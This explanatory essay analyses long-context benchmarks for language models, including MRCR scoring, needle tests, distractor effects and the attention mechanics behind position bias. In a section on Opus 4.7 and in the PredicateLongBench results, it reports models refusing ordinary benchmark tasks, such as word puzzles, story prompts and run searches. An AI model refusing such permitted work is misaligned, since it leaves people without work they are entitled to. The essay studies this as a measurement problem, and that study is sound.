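Companies often report results on such tests when they release a model with a long context window, because a program can generate the tests at any length. On the hardest version in common use, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 18.5 per cent at about a million tokens. GPT-6 Astra, released a year later, scored 96.3 per cent. The significance of that improvement depends on what the test requires.

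### From one number to eight near-copies

Passkey retrieval, which Mohtashami and Jaggi used in *Landmark Attention* (2023), is the easiest version of the planted-fact test. It hides a random number in filler that repeats a few sentences, such as "The grass is green", and the model has to return the number. Nothing else in the input looks like a number, so the model only has to find the one sentence that differs from the rest.

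Later in 2023, the engineer Greg Kamradt planted one odd sentence in a long run of ordinary essays. He varied the length of the input and the depth of the sentence, and showed the results as a coloured grid with a cell for each combination, so a weak spot in the middle would show. The filler is more natural, but a model can still find the answer just by matching words. The question "Where is the fuse box?", for example, shares the words "fuse box" with the sentence that answers it. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, add that such tasks are local, meaning that the answer sits in one small stretch of text and a model that has found it can ignore everything else.

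*RULER* (2024) made the search harder in several ways. In some of its tasks, the input contains many needles and the model has to find all those that belong to one key. In variable tracking, the input might contain "X1 = 4071" on one page, "X2 = X1" many pages later and "X3 = X2" later still. The model has to name every variable whose value is 4071, and no single sentence gives the answer. In other tasks, it has to name the most frequent words in the input, which it can't work out from any small part of the text. According to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of published scores, only two models kept an average above 90 per cent over *RULER*'s thirteen tasks at 128,000 tokens, Jamba-1.5-large with 95.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 94.4. GPT-4 fell to 81.2, and all three models are now old.

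*NoLiMa* (2025) removes the words shared by the question and the needle. In one example, the needle is that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The opera house is in Dresden, but the model has to supply that fact from its weights because "Dresden" does not appear near the needle. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered 99.3 per cent of such questions correctly in short texts and 69.7 per cent at 32,000 tokens.

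In MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution), by contrast, many passages match the question perfectly. The input is a long conversation in which a user keeps asking a model for poems, essays and other short pieces on various topics. In the eight-needle version, eight of the requests are identical, so the conversation might contain eight different poems about tapirs, and the model has to reproduce the third one. Searching for "poem about tapirs" finds all eight, so the model must also keep track of their order.

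### A small example, scored

Google researchers introduced MRCR in 2024, and OpenAI published its own version in 2025. OpenAI's scoring compares the model's reply with the correct text, character by character:

score = 2M / T

Here M is the number of characters in the stretches that the two texts share in the same order, and T is the total number of characters in both. The question also contains a random code that the model must put at the start of its reply. If the code is missing, the score is zero.

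Suppose a user has asked three times for a line about rain and received "Rain on the roof", "Rain on the road" and "Rain on the sea". The user then asks the model to write the code K7Q followed by the second line. If the model replies "K7Q Rain on the road", the scorer removes the code, finds that all 16 remaining characters are correct, and gives a score of 2 × 16 / 32 = 1. A model that returns the first line after the code matches only the 14 characters of "Rain on the ro", so it gets 2 × 14 / 32 = 0.875. A model that writes "Rain on the road" without the code gets 0, as does one that declines to answer.

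The average score over these four replies is 47 per cent, but this doesn't measure how often the model finds the right line. The model found it in two of the four cases, but got no credit for one of those because the code was missing. It also got most of the credit for a reply that gave the wrong line. The example exaggerates this last problem, because real items are much longer and two poems on the same subject share far less of their text, but a wrong item still earns some credit.

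The eight-needle version also has a natural low baseline. A model that found all eight items and picked one at random would be right one time in eight, so it would score at least 12.5 per cent without knowing which item was the third.

### Scores at about a million tokens

The table gives scores, in per cent, on MRCR v2, the second version of OpenAI's test, with eight needles. K stands for a thousand tokens and M for a million. The scores come from the survey, the website CodingFleet and *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model.

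| Model | Shorter inputs | Longest inputs | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.8 (256K) | 18.5 (1M) | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.4 (256K) | 24.5 (1M) | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0 (256K) | 76.0 (1M) | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.5 (256K–512K) | 36.6 (512K–1M) | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2 (128K–256K) | 32.2 (512K–1M) | CodingFleet |
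| GPT-5.5 | 81.5 (256K–512K) | 74.0 (512K–1M) | CodingFleet |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5 (256K–512K) | 73.8 (512K–1M) | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0 (256K–512K) | 96.3 (512K–1M) | OpenAI |

Only the scores in the last two rows come directly from the developer. The survey took its Claude scores from an Anthropic system card, the company's report on its tests of a new model, and its Gemini 3 Pro scores from the independent site contextarena.ai. For GPT-5.5, CodingFleet cites OpenAI's announcement.

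The rows also differ in how much thinking, or text written before answering, the models were allowed. This makes a large difference on MRCR, because a model can use that text to list and number the eight poems, then copy out the third. Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking. Other published figures for it are 91.9 per cent at 256K tokens and 78.3 per cent at a million, probably from a different thinking setting. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports its highest score across all effort levels.

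Scores for the same model vary with how the test is run. *Long Context Benchmarks* lists three for GPT-5.2 with eight needles: 77.0 per cent for inputs of 128K to 256K, and, at 256K, 70.0 for OpenAI's aggregate and 63.9 from contextarena.ai. The number of needles matters even more. Google has quoted 91.5 per cent at 128K for a Gemini model, but the survey suggests that it may have used an easier variant, since Gemini 2.5 Pro scored at most 58.0 with eight needles at that length. A ten-point gap between two models in the table is therefore weak evidence of a real difference if their scores come from different testers.

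The rise in OpenAI's own scores is far too large for that explanation. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, scored 36.6 per cent in the longest range, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 96.3 per cent. Willison (2026) writes in *GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the lasting problems with long contexts. That seems a fair reading of the numbers for returning the right one of eight similar items, although OpenAI measured the scores itself and gives none for Claude or Gemini alongside them.

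Sonnet 4.5, at the bottom of the table, did better at a million tokens than at 256K, the opposite of what we would expect if longer inputs are harder. Both scores are close to what random choice among the eight items would give, so the difference may well come from noise or from the settings.

A model that scores low on MRCR can still handle other long-document tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 16.4 per cent on MRCR at a million tokens. On LongBench Pro, which tests understanding of long documents, it scored 71.8 at 256K tokens and 74.5 at 8K, according to the same survey. The LongBench Pro tasks are shorter and seldom require a model to tell eight near-copies apart.

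### Why Opus 4.7 scored lower than Opus 4.6

In the table, Opus 4.7 scored less than half as high as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, at a million tokens. Some people attribute the drop to Opus 4.7 declining to answer more often. If they are right, the drop would mostly reflect the model's willingness to do the task rather than its ability to find things.

The evidence that refusals explain Opus 4.7's MRCR score is indirect. In *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi collected reports from people who had tested the model themselves. It refused more than half the time on a set of word-grouping puzzles and refused 13 per cent of the prompts on a short-story test. One commentator described it as less engaged by needle searches. But none of these reports shows that it refused prompts on MRCR. Thezvi instead attributes the score to the fact that Opus 4.6 had used a very large thinking budget, which Opus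 4.7 doesn't support. He offers this as his understanding and cites no experiment, but it fits what the task requires, and the refusal explanation has no comparable support.

On the word puzzles that Opus 4.7 answered, it scored 90.9 per cent, against 94.7 per cent for Opus 4.6. Its poor overall result on the puzzles came mostly from refusals and only slightly from worse answers. Counting refusals on MRCR would separate these two causes there too.

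Opus 4.7's results on GraphWalks, another long-context test, also make it unlikely that the model has generally lost access to distant text. GraphWalks presents a long list of links between points with meaningless names. In its harder task, the model has to name all the points exactly a given number of steps from a starting point. Each step requires searching the list again for links from the points found in the previous step. *Long Context Benchmarks* puts Opus 4.6 at about 40 per cent on this task at a million tokens, while thezvi reports 58.6 per cent for Opus 4.7 at 256K to a million. The ranges don't match exactly, but a model that could no longer reach most of its context should not have improved.

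In the original version of GraphWalks, a model could also lose marks after finding everything it needed. The benchmark's F1 score combines the share of correct points that the model names with the share of named points that are correct. When there were no correct points to name, the original formula gave zero to a model that correctly returned an empty list. Anthropic gave such answers full marks in its tests of Opus 4.6. It also reworded the harder task, because the original could mean either the points exactly at a certain depth or all the points up to it, and models had interpreted it in different ways.

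### Finding words that the question doesn't describe

In all the needle tests so far, the question describes the target by its words, its meaning or its place in a series. Jain and Velingker's PredicateLongBench gives only a condition that the target has to satisfy. In the basic version, the input is a list of about 26,000 random letter strings, or 128,000 tokens, and the task is to find the one run of five neighbouring strings that is in alphabetical order. In a simpler version, each of the five strings has to meet its own condition, such as containing certain letters. Each version has 100 lists, and a program can check every answer.

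The next table gives the results for three models with high reasoning effort, in per cent.

| Task | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given letters: find a run | 87 | 95 | 93 |
| Given letters: find every run | 99 | 93 | 59 |
| The same, with many partial matches | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Alphabetical order: find a run of five | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| Alphabetical order: find the longest run | 23 | 12 | 2 |
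| Run of five, with eight scattered decoys | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Run of five, with the decoys clustered around it | 98 | 70 | 64 |

The first two rows show a clear case of refusal, which the Opus 4.7 example lacks. Opus 4.6 failed on 13 of the 100 lists when asked to find a run with the given letters, and all 13 failures were refusals. When asked for every such run, it got 99 right, although each list still contained only one. With reasoning switched off, the same change of wording raised its score from 53 to 90. Someone who saw only the score of 87 would have concluded that Opus 4.6 overlooks about one run in eight, but it had declined to answer in those cases and may not have looked for the run.

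Gemini 3.1 Pro's score, by contrast, fell from 93 to 59 when it was asked to find every run instead of just one. The correct answer is the same for both requests, but a model asked for one run can stop as soon as it finds it, whereas finding every run requires using the entire input to rule out any others.

The gap between finding and reasoning is widest without reasoning effort. In that setting, GPT-5.4 found the run of strings with the given letters on 96 of 100 lists, but found the alphabetical run on only 2. Both tasks fill the context with random strings and use a target five strings long. However, a model can check for letters one string at a time, whereas checking alphabetical order requires comparing neighbouring strings. Jain and Velingker suspect that models represent single words more reliably than relations between pairs. High reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4's score on the alphabetical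 task from 2 to 62 and Opus 4.6's from 25 to 97, so writing out the comparisons makes up for much of the weakness.

Veseli and colleagues could test separately whether a model had retrieved a fact and whether it had reasoned with it. The alphabetical task doesn't allow this, because a model has to compare the strings to identify which ones to retrieve. When the models gave a wrong run, its first string was always wrong, so they had failed to find the right place rather than just made a mistake in copying.

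The most common cause of failure was reaching the output limit of 16,000 tokens before finishing the search. With a limit of 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 found 92 per cent of the alphabetical runs, up from 62. But when Jain and Velingker filled the same 128,000 tokens of input with 60,000 shorter strings, it found only 10 per cent, even with the higher output limit. They also gave Opus 4.6 four times its usual output limit on five queries where it had run out. It either ran out again or wrote 50,000 to 60,000 tokens and then refused. A person given ten minutes with the same list on paper would probably fail too, even though they could read every string. These scores therefore reflect how much work the search takes at least as much as what information the model can access.

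The effect of the decoys is the strangest result. Each decoy is a run of five strings that would be in alphabetical order if two neighbouring strings in its interior were swapped. Scattering eight of them through the list cut Opus 4.6's score from 97 per cent to 1 per cent. But a list of 26,000 random strings already contains more than 400 such runs by chance, since about one in sixty random groups of five has this pattern. An exhaustive search has to reject all of those anyway, so eight more should hardly matter.

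So the models are probably not searching exhaustively, and they seem to be drawn more to the planted runs than to the accidental ones. Jain and Velingker speculate that decoys clustered around the target form a distinctive region the models can go to directly. That would explain why clustering restores the score, but not why scattered decoys lower it so much more than the hundreds of near-misses already in the list. The effect also depends on the material. In word lists from real documents of up to 365,000 tokens, scattered decoys lowered Opus 4.6 only from 61 to 49 and left GPT-5.4 at 36.

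A high MRCR score doesn't carry over to every long-context task. GPT-5.4 scored 86.0 per cent on MRCR with eight similar items at 64K to 128K, but at 128K it found none of the alphabetical runs among eight scattered decoys. It is unclear whether the newest models still show such a gap, because Jain and Velingker's results include neither GPT-6 Astra nor any Claude model after Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's announcement of Astra gives only two long-context scores, both for MRCR.

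OpenAI has since released a successor. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model more than doubled Claude Fable 5.2's pass rate on a set of legal assignments, which require a model to find the relevant facts across several documents and apply them to a detailed brief. These assignments are much closer to ordinary work than lists of random strings are, but a model can fail one because of its search, legal reasoning or drafting, and the pass rate doesn't show which was at fault.

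### Accuracy by position behind the average

Kamradt's grid showed how well a model did at every depth. The usual MRCR score is a single average over conversations in which the wanted item appears in different places, so it can hide a region where the model does badly. If the items are spread evenly, a model that scores 100 per cent in nine-tenths of its context window and 63 per cent in the remaining tenth averages 96.3 per cent, which is GPT-6 Astra's score in the longest range. Nothing suggests that Astra has such a weak region, but its score doesn't rule one out.

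Astra's score of 100 per cent between 256K and 512K is more informative, because a perfect average means it made no errors at any position tested. A model with a weak position could still get a perfect score by chance. If only ten of the test conversations had the wanted item in a particular tenth of the window, a model that failed there one time in five would still get all ten right about one time in nine.

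Even a breakdown of MRCR scores by position would be hard to interpret. If eight poems are placed at random in a conversation, the first will on average be a ninth of the way through, the fourth and fifth on either side of the middle, and the eighth near the end. Identifying the first or last poem also takes less counting than identifying the fourth, so a dip in the middle could come from trouble with counting rather than from position. To separate the effects of counting and position, an experimenter would have to keep asking for the fourth poem while moving the whole group, so that the fourth is sometimes near the start of the conversation and sometimes near the end.

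## Is the loss caused by length, or by what fills the context?

Accuracy often falls as an input gets longer, but adding text also changes what the input contains and can move the relevant information. If the letting agent adds three hundred pages to the handover file, the sentence about the fuse box may end up further from the start or from the question. The new pages may contain gardening advice, or the handover files of forty other houses, each with its own fuse box. A drop in accuracy can therefore combine the effects of position, length and content, and only the effect of position is positional neglect.

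### Eighteen models on simple tasks

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on tasks that stayed equally simple as the input grew. Chroma sells a database for searching documents and picking out a few relevant passages, which is worth more if models handle long inputs badly. But the company published its code, so others can check the results.

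One question in the main experiment was what the best writing advice from a college classmate had been. Chroma's researchers wrote eight needles that answered it with varying directness, and placed them in essays or scientific papers at eight input lengths and 11 positions. In short inputs, the better models handled even the indirect needles. Accuracy fell as the input grew, and it fell faster for needles that resembled the question less. The needle and the question stayed the same, so their difficulty can't explain the fall. Position can't explain it either, because the researchers found no notable difference between the 11 positions.

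Content grew along with length, so length may not be the only cause of the loss. Chroma chose needles about writing advice to blend into the essays, where writing is a common topic. It checked that nothing else in the essays answered the question, but a longer run of essays still contains more remarks about writing. Two further experiments confirm that content matters. Adding a single distractor, such as a sentence about the best writing tip from a college professor, lowered accuracy, and four distractors lowered it further, especially in long inputs. All 18 models also did better when the researchers shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text, which changes neither its length nor its words. Chroma does not propose a mechanism for these effects.

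The most realistic test used 306 questions about a user's past chats. The models saw either the whole history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens, and all of them did much better with the short version. Claude Sonnet 4 told one user that the history didn't give the dates of a gardening workshop and of planting some tomatoes. Both dates were in the history, so the model clearly overlooked part of its context. But the two versions differ in length, in the position of the relevant parts and in the amount of related chat, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference was responsible.

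Some studies that set out to isolate length have the same problem. In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) lengthened inputs from 256 to 2,048 tokens by adding text from other questions in the same dataset, so the added text was the same kind as the evidence. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 57.5 to 30.5 per cent on questions that combine facts from several articles, and from 63.5 to 57.0 per cent on questions about a single passage. They also suggest a simple model in which the evidence receives attention in proportion to its share of the tokens. That would cut its attention to an eighth between the shortest and longest inputs, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of only 6.5 points on the single-passage questions.

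### What one rival costs

Under the softmax formula, a few high-scoring tokens can outweigh thousands of low-scoring ones. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the target be a single token with a score of 12, among 32,000 neutral tokens that each score 0. Since exp(12) is about 162,755 and exp(0) is 1,

weight on target = 162,755 / (162,755 + 32,000) ≈ 0.84

The target keeps most of the attention although it is one token in 32,001. Now add one rival that also scores 12:

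weight on target = 162,755 / (162,755 + 162,755 + 32,000) ≈ 0.46

The rival reduces the target's attention weight as much as another 163,000 neutral tokens would. If the rival scored 10 instead of 12, the target's weight would be 0.75.

In this example, length alone can lower the target's weight, which is only 0.14 with a million neutral tokens and no rival. A modest rise in the target's score, to about 15.4, would restore the weight to 0.84. Each tenfold increase in neutral text requires another 2.3 points to keep the weight there.

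In a real model the filler doesn't all score 0, and adding more of it makes it more likely that some token scores high by accident. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) analyze this effect for a single retrieval step in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*. If the scores of N rivals follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the highest of them grows roughly as σ√(2 ln N), and the target's score has to rise with it. Going from a thousand rivals to a million raises this maximum from about 3.7σ to 5.3σ. N counts only the tokens with a realistic chance of scoring near the target, which may be far fewer than the tokens in the input. The derivation also assumes that the scores are independent, which is only roughly true of real text.

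In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) measured such scores in the Llama-3.1-8B heads that attend most to the passage with the answer. That passage scored 7 to 10 points above a repeated filler sentence, but only 2 to 3 points above passages on the same subject that didn't contain the answer. These related passages scored an average of 5.83 points above the repeated sentence, so a token from one of them received about 340 times as much attention as a token of the repeated sentence.

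### Hiding the added text

If the added tokens received no attention, they couldn't draw attention away from the target, so any remaining loss would have to come from something else. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested this by splitting short problems into evidence and a question, and putting filler that received no attention between them. The problems were school maths, multiple-choice exam questions, programming, and adding up three numbers from a list of fifty.

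The first test used ordinary essays as filler. With 30,000 tokens in total, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 exam questions word for word, but its accuracy on them dropped by 24.2 per cent. The model recited and solved the questions in separate runs, so the result shows that it could copy the text when prompted, but not that it drew on the full text while solving them.

Next they masked the filler, setting its attention weight to zero for every later token, but still counted it when numbering positions. The model could then attend only to the evidence and the question, as in the short prompt, except for a large gap in position numbers between them. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, without filler and with 30,000 masked tokens.

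| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, masked filler | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, masked filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of three numbers | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| School maths | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| Exam questions | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| Programming | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

The smallest loss is 7.9 points, for Mistral on programming. Du and colleagues conclude that length alone lowers performance, even when nothing distracts the model.

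Filling the gap with visible blank spaces also lowered the scores of both Llama and Mistral by at least 7 points on every task at 30,000 tokens. When the spaces were moved in front of the evidence, so that the evidence was right next to the question, Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17. Distance from the question therefore can't explain the whole loss. Larger models lost less. GPT-4o lost 7 points on school maths and 1 on the exam questions, and Gemini 2.0 gained about 6 on school maths.

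Du and colleagues also report a remedy, in which the model first recites the evidence and then solves the problem in a fresh prompt that contains the recited evidence and the question but none of the long text. This shortens the input, so we can't tell from the results whether reciting the evidence at the end of the long prompt would help. With about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, the remedy raised Mistral's accuracy on school maths from 35.5 to 66.7 per cent. It also raised accuracy from 70.6 to 76.2 per cent with no filler, so a few points of the gain probably come from working in two steps. For GPT-4o on two question-answering tasks from *RULER*, the gain was at most 4 points and was no larger at 128,000 tokens than at 4,000.

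### Putting the hidden text back

Yinuo Liu (2026), who did not work on *Lost in the Middle*, argues in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* that masking is a poor way to isolate length. The experiments place a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821." at a random depth in the input and ask five open models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, for the river's code. The statement appears alone, among neutral filler, among the same filler masked, or among other statements of the same form. The neutral filler is random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence.

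On Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32,000 tokens, accuracy was 96 to 99 per cent with the neutral filler visible and 48 to 54 per cent with the same filler masked. The target was equally far from the question in both cases. If length or distance caused the loss, accuracy should have been at least as low with the filler visible. Liu suggests that the masked prompt is unfamiliar as well as long, because training never includes a jump of thousands of positions with nothing in between. There was a hint of this in the earlier results, where Llama's programming score fell by 50 points with masking and by 19.4 with visible blank spaces.

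This reply is strong for retrieval but less complete for reasoning. On the exam questions, Liu found the same masking loss as before, 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens in two other models. The comparison with visible filler stops at 4,096 tokens and uses only Qwen2.5-1.5B, which scored 59.1 per cent without filler, 57.5 with neutral text, 53.9 with that text masked, and 36.0 with blank spaces. The blank spaces, which Du and colleagues had chosen as the least distracting filler, were by far the most harmful. Thousands of consecutive spaces are unusual input, and neither they nor masked tokens seem to isolate the effect of length.

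The essay results are harder to explain, because nothing in the essays could be mistaken for an entry in the list. On the task of adding three numbers, about 7,000 tokens of essays cut Llama's accuracy from 96 per cent to below 40 per cent, although its ability to recite the list fell by only 8 points. But the fifty entries resemble one another, so a small loss of attention may be enough to make a model confuse them. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, even unrelated filler could substantially reduce accuracy on tasks that already contain similar items.

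### Contradictions and look-alikes

The fourth kind of input replaced the neutral filler with statements of the same form as the target. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy dropped to between 11 and 21 per cent at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

Most of the drop in score comes from statements that contradict the target, rather than from similar text hiding it. The competing statements use 51 nouns at random, so many of them give a different code for the river. In an input of 32,000 tokens, about fifty statements contradict the target, and nothing marks 4821 as the right code. A careful human reader couldn't answer the question either. The low score is therefore weak evidence about whether the model could find the target, because finding it wouldn't settle which code to give.

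Some of the shorter inputs happen to contain no contradiction, which allows a better comparison. On inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models scored 97 to 100 per cent when there was no contradiction and 25 to 52 per cent when there was at least one. For Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens, a single contradiction cut the probability of the right code to about a quarter of its value in the short input, and six or more cut it to about 3 per cent (both are geometric means). Statements about the codes of other things had little effect. But every input of 4,096 tokens or more contained a contradiction, so Liu couldn't measure the effect of look-alike statements alone at greater lengths.

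Ghaffari and colleagues gave models 300 records, about 20,000 tokens in all, and asked for a fact from one of them. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 both scored 100 per cent when the other records were unrelated. When the others had the same format but described different people or things, Claude scored 88.9 per cent and GPT-4.1 96.7. Records about someone with the same surname lowered accuracy less, perhaps because the models could still tell them apart by first name. The samples were small, so Claude's loss of 11 points could plausibly be anything from 3 to 22, and GPT-4.1's could be chance. Still, similar records appear to reduce accuracy at this length even when they don't contradict the target, though much less than contradictory records do.

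Liu cites Wang and Sun (2025), who discuss a related effect in which a key's earlier values disrupt recall of its latest one. They interpret this effect as a limit on working memory, but a model that has trouble telling similar items apart may still be able to hold more than a few.

Liu also tested whether attention to the target predicted the failures. For each model, Liu took the eight heads that attended most to the target in the short input and averaged the weight they gave it from the last token of the question. The loss was the logarithm of how many times less probable the right code had become. Over 126,473 trials at 512 to 2,048 tokens, the logarithm of this average weight explained 35 to 58 per cent of the variance in the loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of the input's length explained 2 to 8 per cent.

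The contrast partly reflects the design. Length varied only fourfold in these trials, while the number of contradictions went from none to six or more, so length had less chance to explain the loss. In the inputs without contradictions, attention explained only 2 to 10 per cent of the variance, though there was little loss left to explain. Liu also never altered the attention to see whether the answers would change. A model about to give a rival code presumably attends to that code, so low attention on the target could result from the wrong choice as well as cause it. Apart from the exam questions, all the evidence comes from one artificial task and from models of at most 3 billion parameters, far smaller than those people use for long documents.

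Attention to the target can also fall without harm. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the target's share of attention had dropped to about 0.35, and then rose steeply. If other models behave similarly, a fall from 0.84 to 0.46 like the one in the worked example needn't change the answer.

### Ordinary search results

Fifty contradictions and 32,000 random numbers are both unlike what most real documents contain. The passages that a search system returns fall somewhere between the two, and the evidence from them gives more support to length as the cause of the loss.

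Gao and colleagues filled 128,000 tokens with passages and varied only the share of hard distractors, which are related passages that don't contain the answer. Accuracy fell fastest while that share was small. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions, raising the share from zero to 10 per cent caused 58 per cent of the total loss. This pattern is expected if each hard-distractor token gets 340 times as much attention as a token of harmless filler, because hard distractors would then take about 97 per cent of the attention given to the filler when they make up a tenth of it.

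A second experiment suggests the opposite. The researchers started with about 26,000 tokens of hard distractors and 102,000 of random Wikipedia passages, and removed only the random passages. Accuracy rose in both models they tested. As the input shrank to 47,000 tokens, accuracy rose about as much as when they removed hard distractors from an input with the opposite mixture. Removing hard distractors was clearly better only once hardly any were left. Since the hard distractors stayed the same in the first series, the gain there must have come from removing text that was mostly irrelevant to the question. Either length matters by itself here, or random Wikipedia passages are less neutral than one sentence repeated.

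Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, kept the length fixed at about 1,500 tokens and replaced strong rivals with weaker ones. Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the exact answer to 51.5 per cent of the questions when it saw only the right snippet, and to 22.0 per cent when it also saw 19 strong rivals. Replacing 15 of the 19 raised the score only to 26.5 per cent, a gain that could be due to chance. The share of replies that contained the answer somewhere rose more clearly, by 9 points. The rest of the loss may not be due to length, because four strong rivals remained in the input and, if Gao and colleagues are right, the first few cause much of the harm.

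Other results also fit poorly with a fixed loss per token. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) added 1 to 300 tokens of irrelevant text and found that the correct answer's score fell until about 50 tokens, then levelled off. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that reasoning models were less accurate and produced longer reasoning when distractors were more similar to the question, but longer distractors did not lengthen the reasoning.

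### What can be charged to position or length

The dip in *Lost in the Middle* can be attributed to position, since only the place of the right passage changed. It also remained when the distractors were weaker, so competition wasn't the whole reason the middle did worse. A falling average over longer inputs doesn't by itself show an effect of position. GPT-5.4's drop on MRCR between its two length ranges, for example, may have nothing to do with position, since the longer conversations also contain more poems and essays that resemble the one the model has to find.

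For simple lookups among neutral text, very little of the loss can be attributed to length, at least up to 32,000 tokens in the one small model that Liu tested that far. (Another, OLMo-2-1B, had already fallen to 91 per cent at 2,048 tokens.) For tasks that require calculation or combining facts, adding unrelated text does seem to reduce accuracy. How much of that is due to length remains uncertain, because the controls that seemed cleanest, masking and blank spaces, turned out to reduce accuracy themselves. An experiment could settle this by surrounding a reasoning problem with several kinds of ordinary, visible text and checking whether the loss depends on the kind.

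None of these controlled comparisons goes beyond 131,000 tokens. The arithmetic suggests that neutral text alone could cause a loss at a million tokens, unless training has taught the model to score the target higher as the input grows. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect MRCR scores suggest that a model can learn to distinguish a target from seven close distractors, even at that length.

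## Why does a transformer favour some positions?

The attention formula treats all earlier positions alike, so a model's bias toward the start or end of its input must come from something else. Part of this bias comes from the network's structure and exists before training begins. Training then adds other biases and can remove some of the structural ones.

### Early tokens count several times

The causal mask prevents each position from attending to later ones, so every position can attend to the first token of a prompt, but only the last position can attend to the last token. This gives the first token an advantage at the last position, starting in the second layer. By then, the vector at each position contains a mixture of the tokens before it, so the last position receives the first token both directly and through every token in between. A single layer gives the first token no such advantage,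 because the last position can attend to every token directly.

Four tokens are enough to show this. Suppose that each position divides its attention equally among itself and all earlier positions, as it roughly does in an untrained network, where the scores are close to zero. After one layer, the vectors have this composition:

| Vector at position | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
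| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

In the second layer, position 4 averages the four rows. The first token's share is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4, or about 0.52. The second, third and fourth tokens make up about 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06, so the last token contributes least to the vector at its own position.

Attention in a trained model is far from uniform, but Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that the drift towards the start doesn't depend on uniformity. If the query and key matrices stay within fixed bounds, softmax gives every readable position at least some minimum weight, ε. For every token j after the first, they show that

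share of token j after t layers ≤ C × (1 − (j − 1)ε)^t

where C is a constant. The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as layers are added, whatever the text is about. In an infinitely deep network of this kind, the last position would draw on the first token and nothing else.

For long inputs with uniform attention, Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derived the exact influence of each place. If x is how far through the input a token stands, from 0 to 1, its influence after H layers is

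(ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

where 1 would be an even share. With one layer the result is 1 everywhere. With two, a token 1 per cent of the way through has 4.6 times an even share, a token halfway through has 0.69, and a token nine-tenths of the way through has 0.11.

This account doesn't produce a U-shaped curve, because influence only falls from start to end. It also predicts that deep models should rely almost entirely on their first token, which they don't. Wu and colleagues, whose theorem leaves out the residual stream, noted this mismatch as an open problem.

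### The residual stream favours the last token

Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so a position keeps some of its own content from layer to layer. We can add this to the example by having each layer average the attention output equally with the position's previous vector.

Over two layers, a quarter of the final vector then comes from skipping attention both times, half from going through it once, and a quarter from going through it twice. The part that skips attention both times comes entirely from token 4. The part that goes through it once comes equally from all four tokens, 0.25 each, and the part that goes through it twice has the shares worked out above. The first token's total share is therefore 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.52, or about 0.26. The table shows each token's share at position 4, and its last row is for a deeper network.

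| Network | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only, two layers | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Half attention, half residual, two layers | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| Half attention, half residual, five layers | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The middle row is U-shaped even without training. This is only an illustration, though, because it leaves out the feedforward networks, the position encoding and the rescaling of vectors between layers. Most importantly, it leaves out the queries and keys, which let a trained model give a relevant token far more than its default share. The shares also measure how much of each token's original vector arrives, not whether the model could answer a question about that token.

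The result is fragile, because the U disappears with five layers (last row) and real models have dozens. After 24 layers of equal averaging, the share of the last token that bypassed attention at every layer would be about one part in 17 million. If attention contributed only a tenth at each layer, that share would be about 8 per cent. Whether the end keeps an advantage depends on how strongly each layer mixes the tokens.

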